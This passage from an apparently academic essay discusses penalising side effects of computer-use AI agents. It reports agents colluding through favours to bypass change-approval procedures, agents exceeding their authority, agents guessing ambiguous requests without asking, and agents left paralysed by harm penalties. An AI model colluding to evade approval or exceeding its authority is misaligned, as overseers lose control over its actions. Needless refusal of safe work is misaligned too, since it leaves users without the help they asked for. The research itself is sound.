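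| Guessing what the user meant | Forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which | 38.8% | Only if the agent knows it is guessing |

The last row depends on $\lambda$. An agent that sees two equally likely emails expects to earn 5 by picking one. A penalty between 5 and 10 would stop it from guessing while still letting it carry out clear requests. But the agent has to notice the ambiguity first, and the models often failed to ask even though their instructions told them to. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) similarly reports that none of the versions it tested learned from training to ask which contact the user meant.

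A more sophisticated deviation measure doesn't necessarily help. Undiscounted relative reachability would hardly penalise the change to the computer's login settings, because anyone with the right access can quickly reverse it, though an intruder might get in first. The same measure would penalise the email reply the user wanted, because nobody can unsend it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* lists guards that block hard-to-reverse actions among current safeguards, and these have the same problem. It also lists giving each action only the permissions it needs, which would suit the login case better, provided someone can say what the task needs.

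The choice between the two inaction baselines also matters on a computer. Suppose a user asks an agent to create an account. The agent starts a background program to watch a folder while it works, then finishes the task without stopping the program. Under the stepwise baseline, the program would keep running if the agent did nothing further, so the agent has no reason to stop it. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to stop the program, but also to delete the account. A list of authorised changes distinguishes the account from the program, because the user asked only for the account.

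Somebody has to write that list for every task, and the list doesn't show how much a violation matters. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether the agent stayed within its authority, but doesn't estimate the harm caused when an agent exceeds it. An agent that must choose between two unauthorised changes would still need a deviation measure.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) offers some direct evidence of how language models respond to penalties. It studies agents that bypass the intended procedure for approving changes by doing one another favours. When the researchers added a penalty for harm and repeatedly told the agents about the harm they had done, some agents stopped making changes, in one case even though the favour had been safe. Others still helped, but more carefully, such as by granting narrower permissions. The penalty produced both the caution its designers wanted and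 the paralysis seen in SafeLife.

In another test, a reviewer was available throughout, so agents could get changes approved in the ordinary way. The rate of favours fell from 54 per cent to zero, and the agents that needed the changes completed their tasks 93 per cent of the time, up from 54 per cent.
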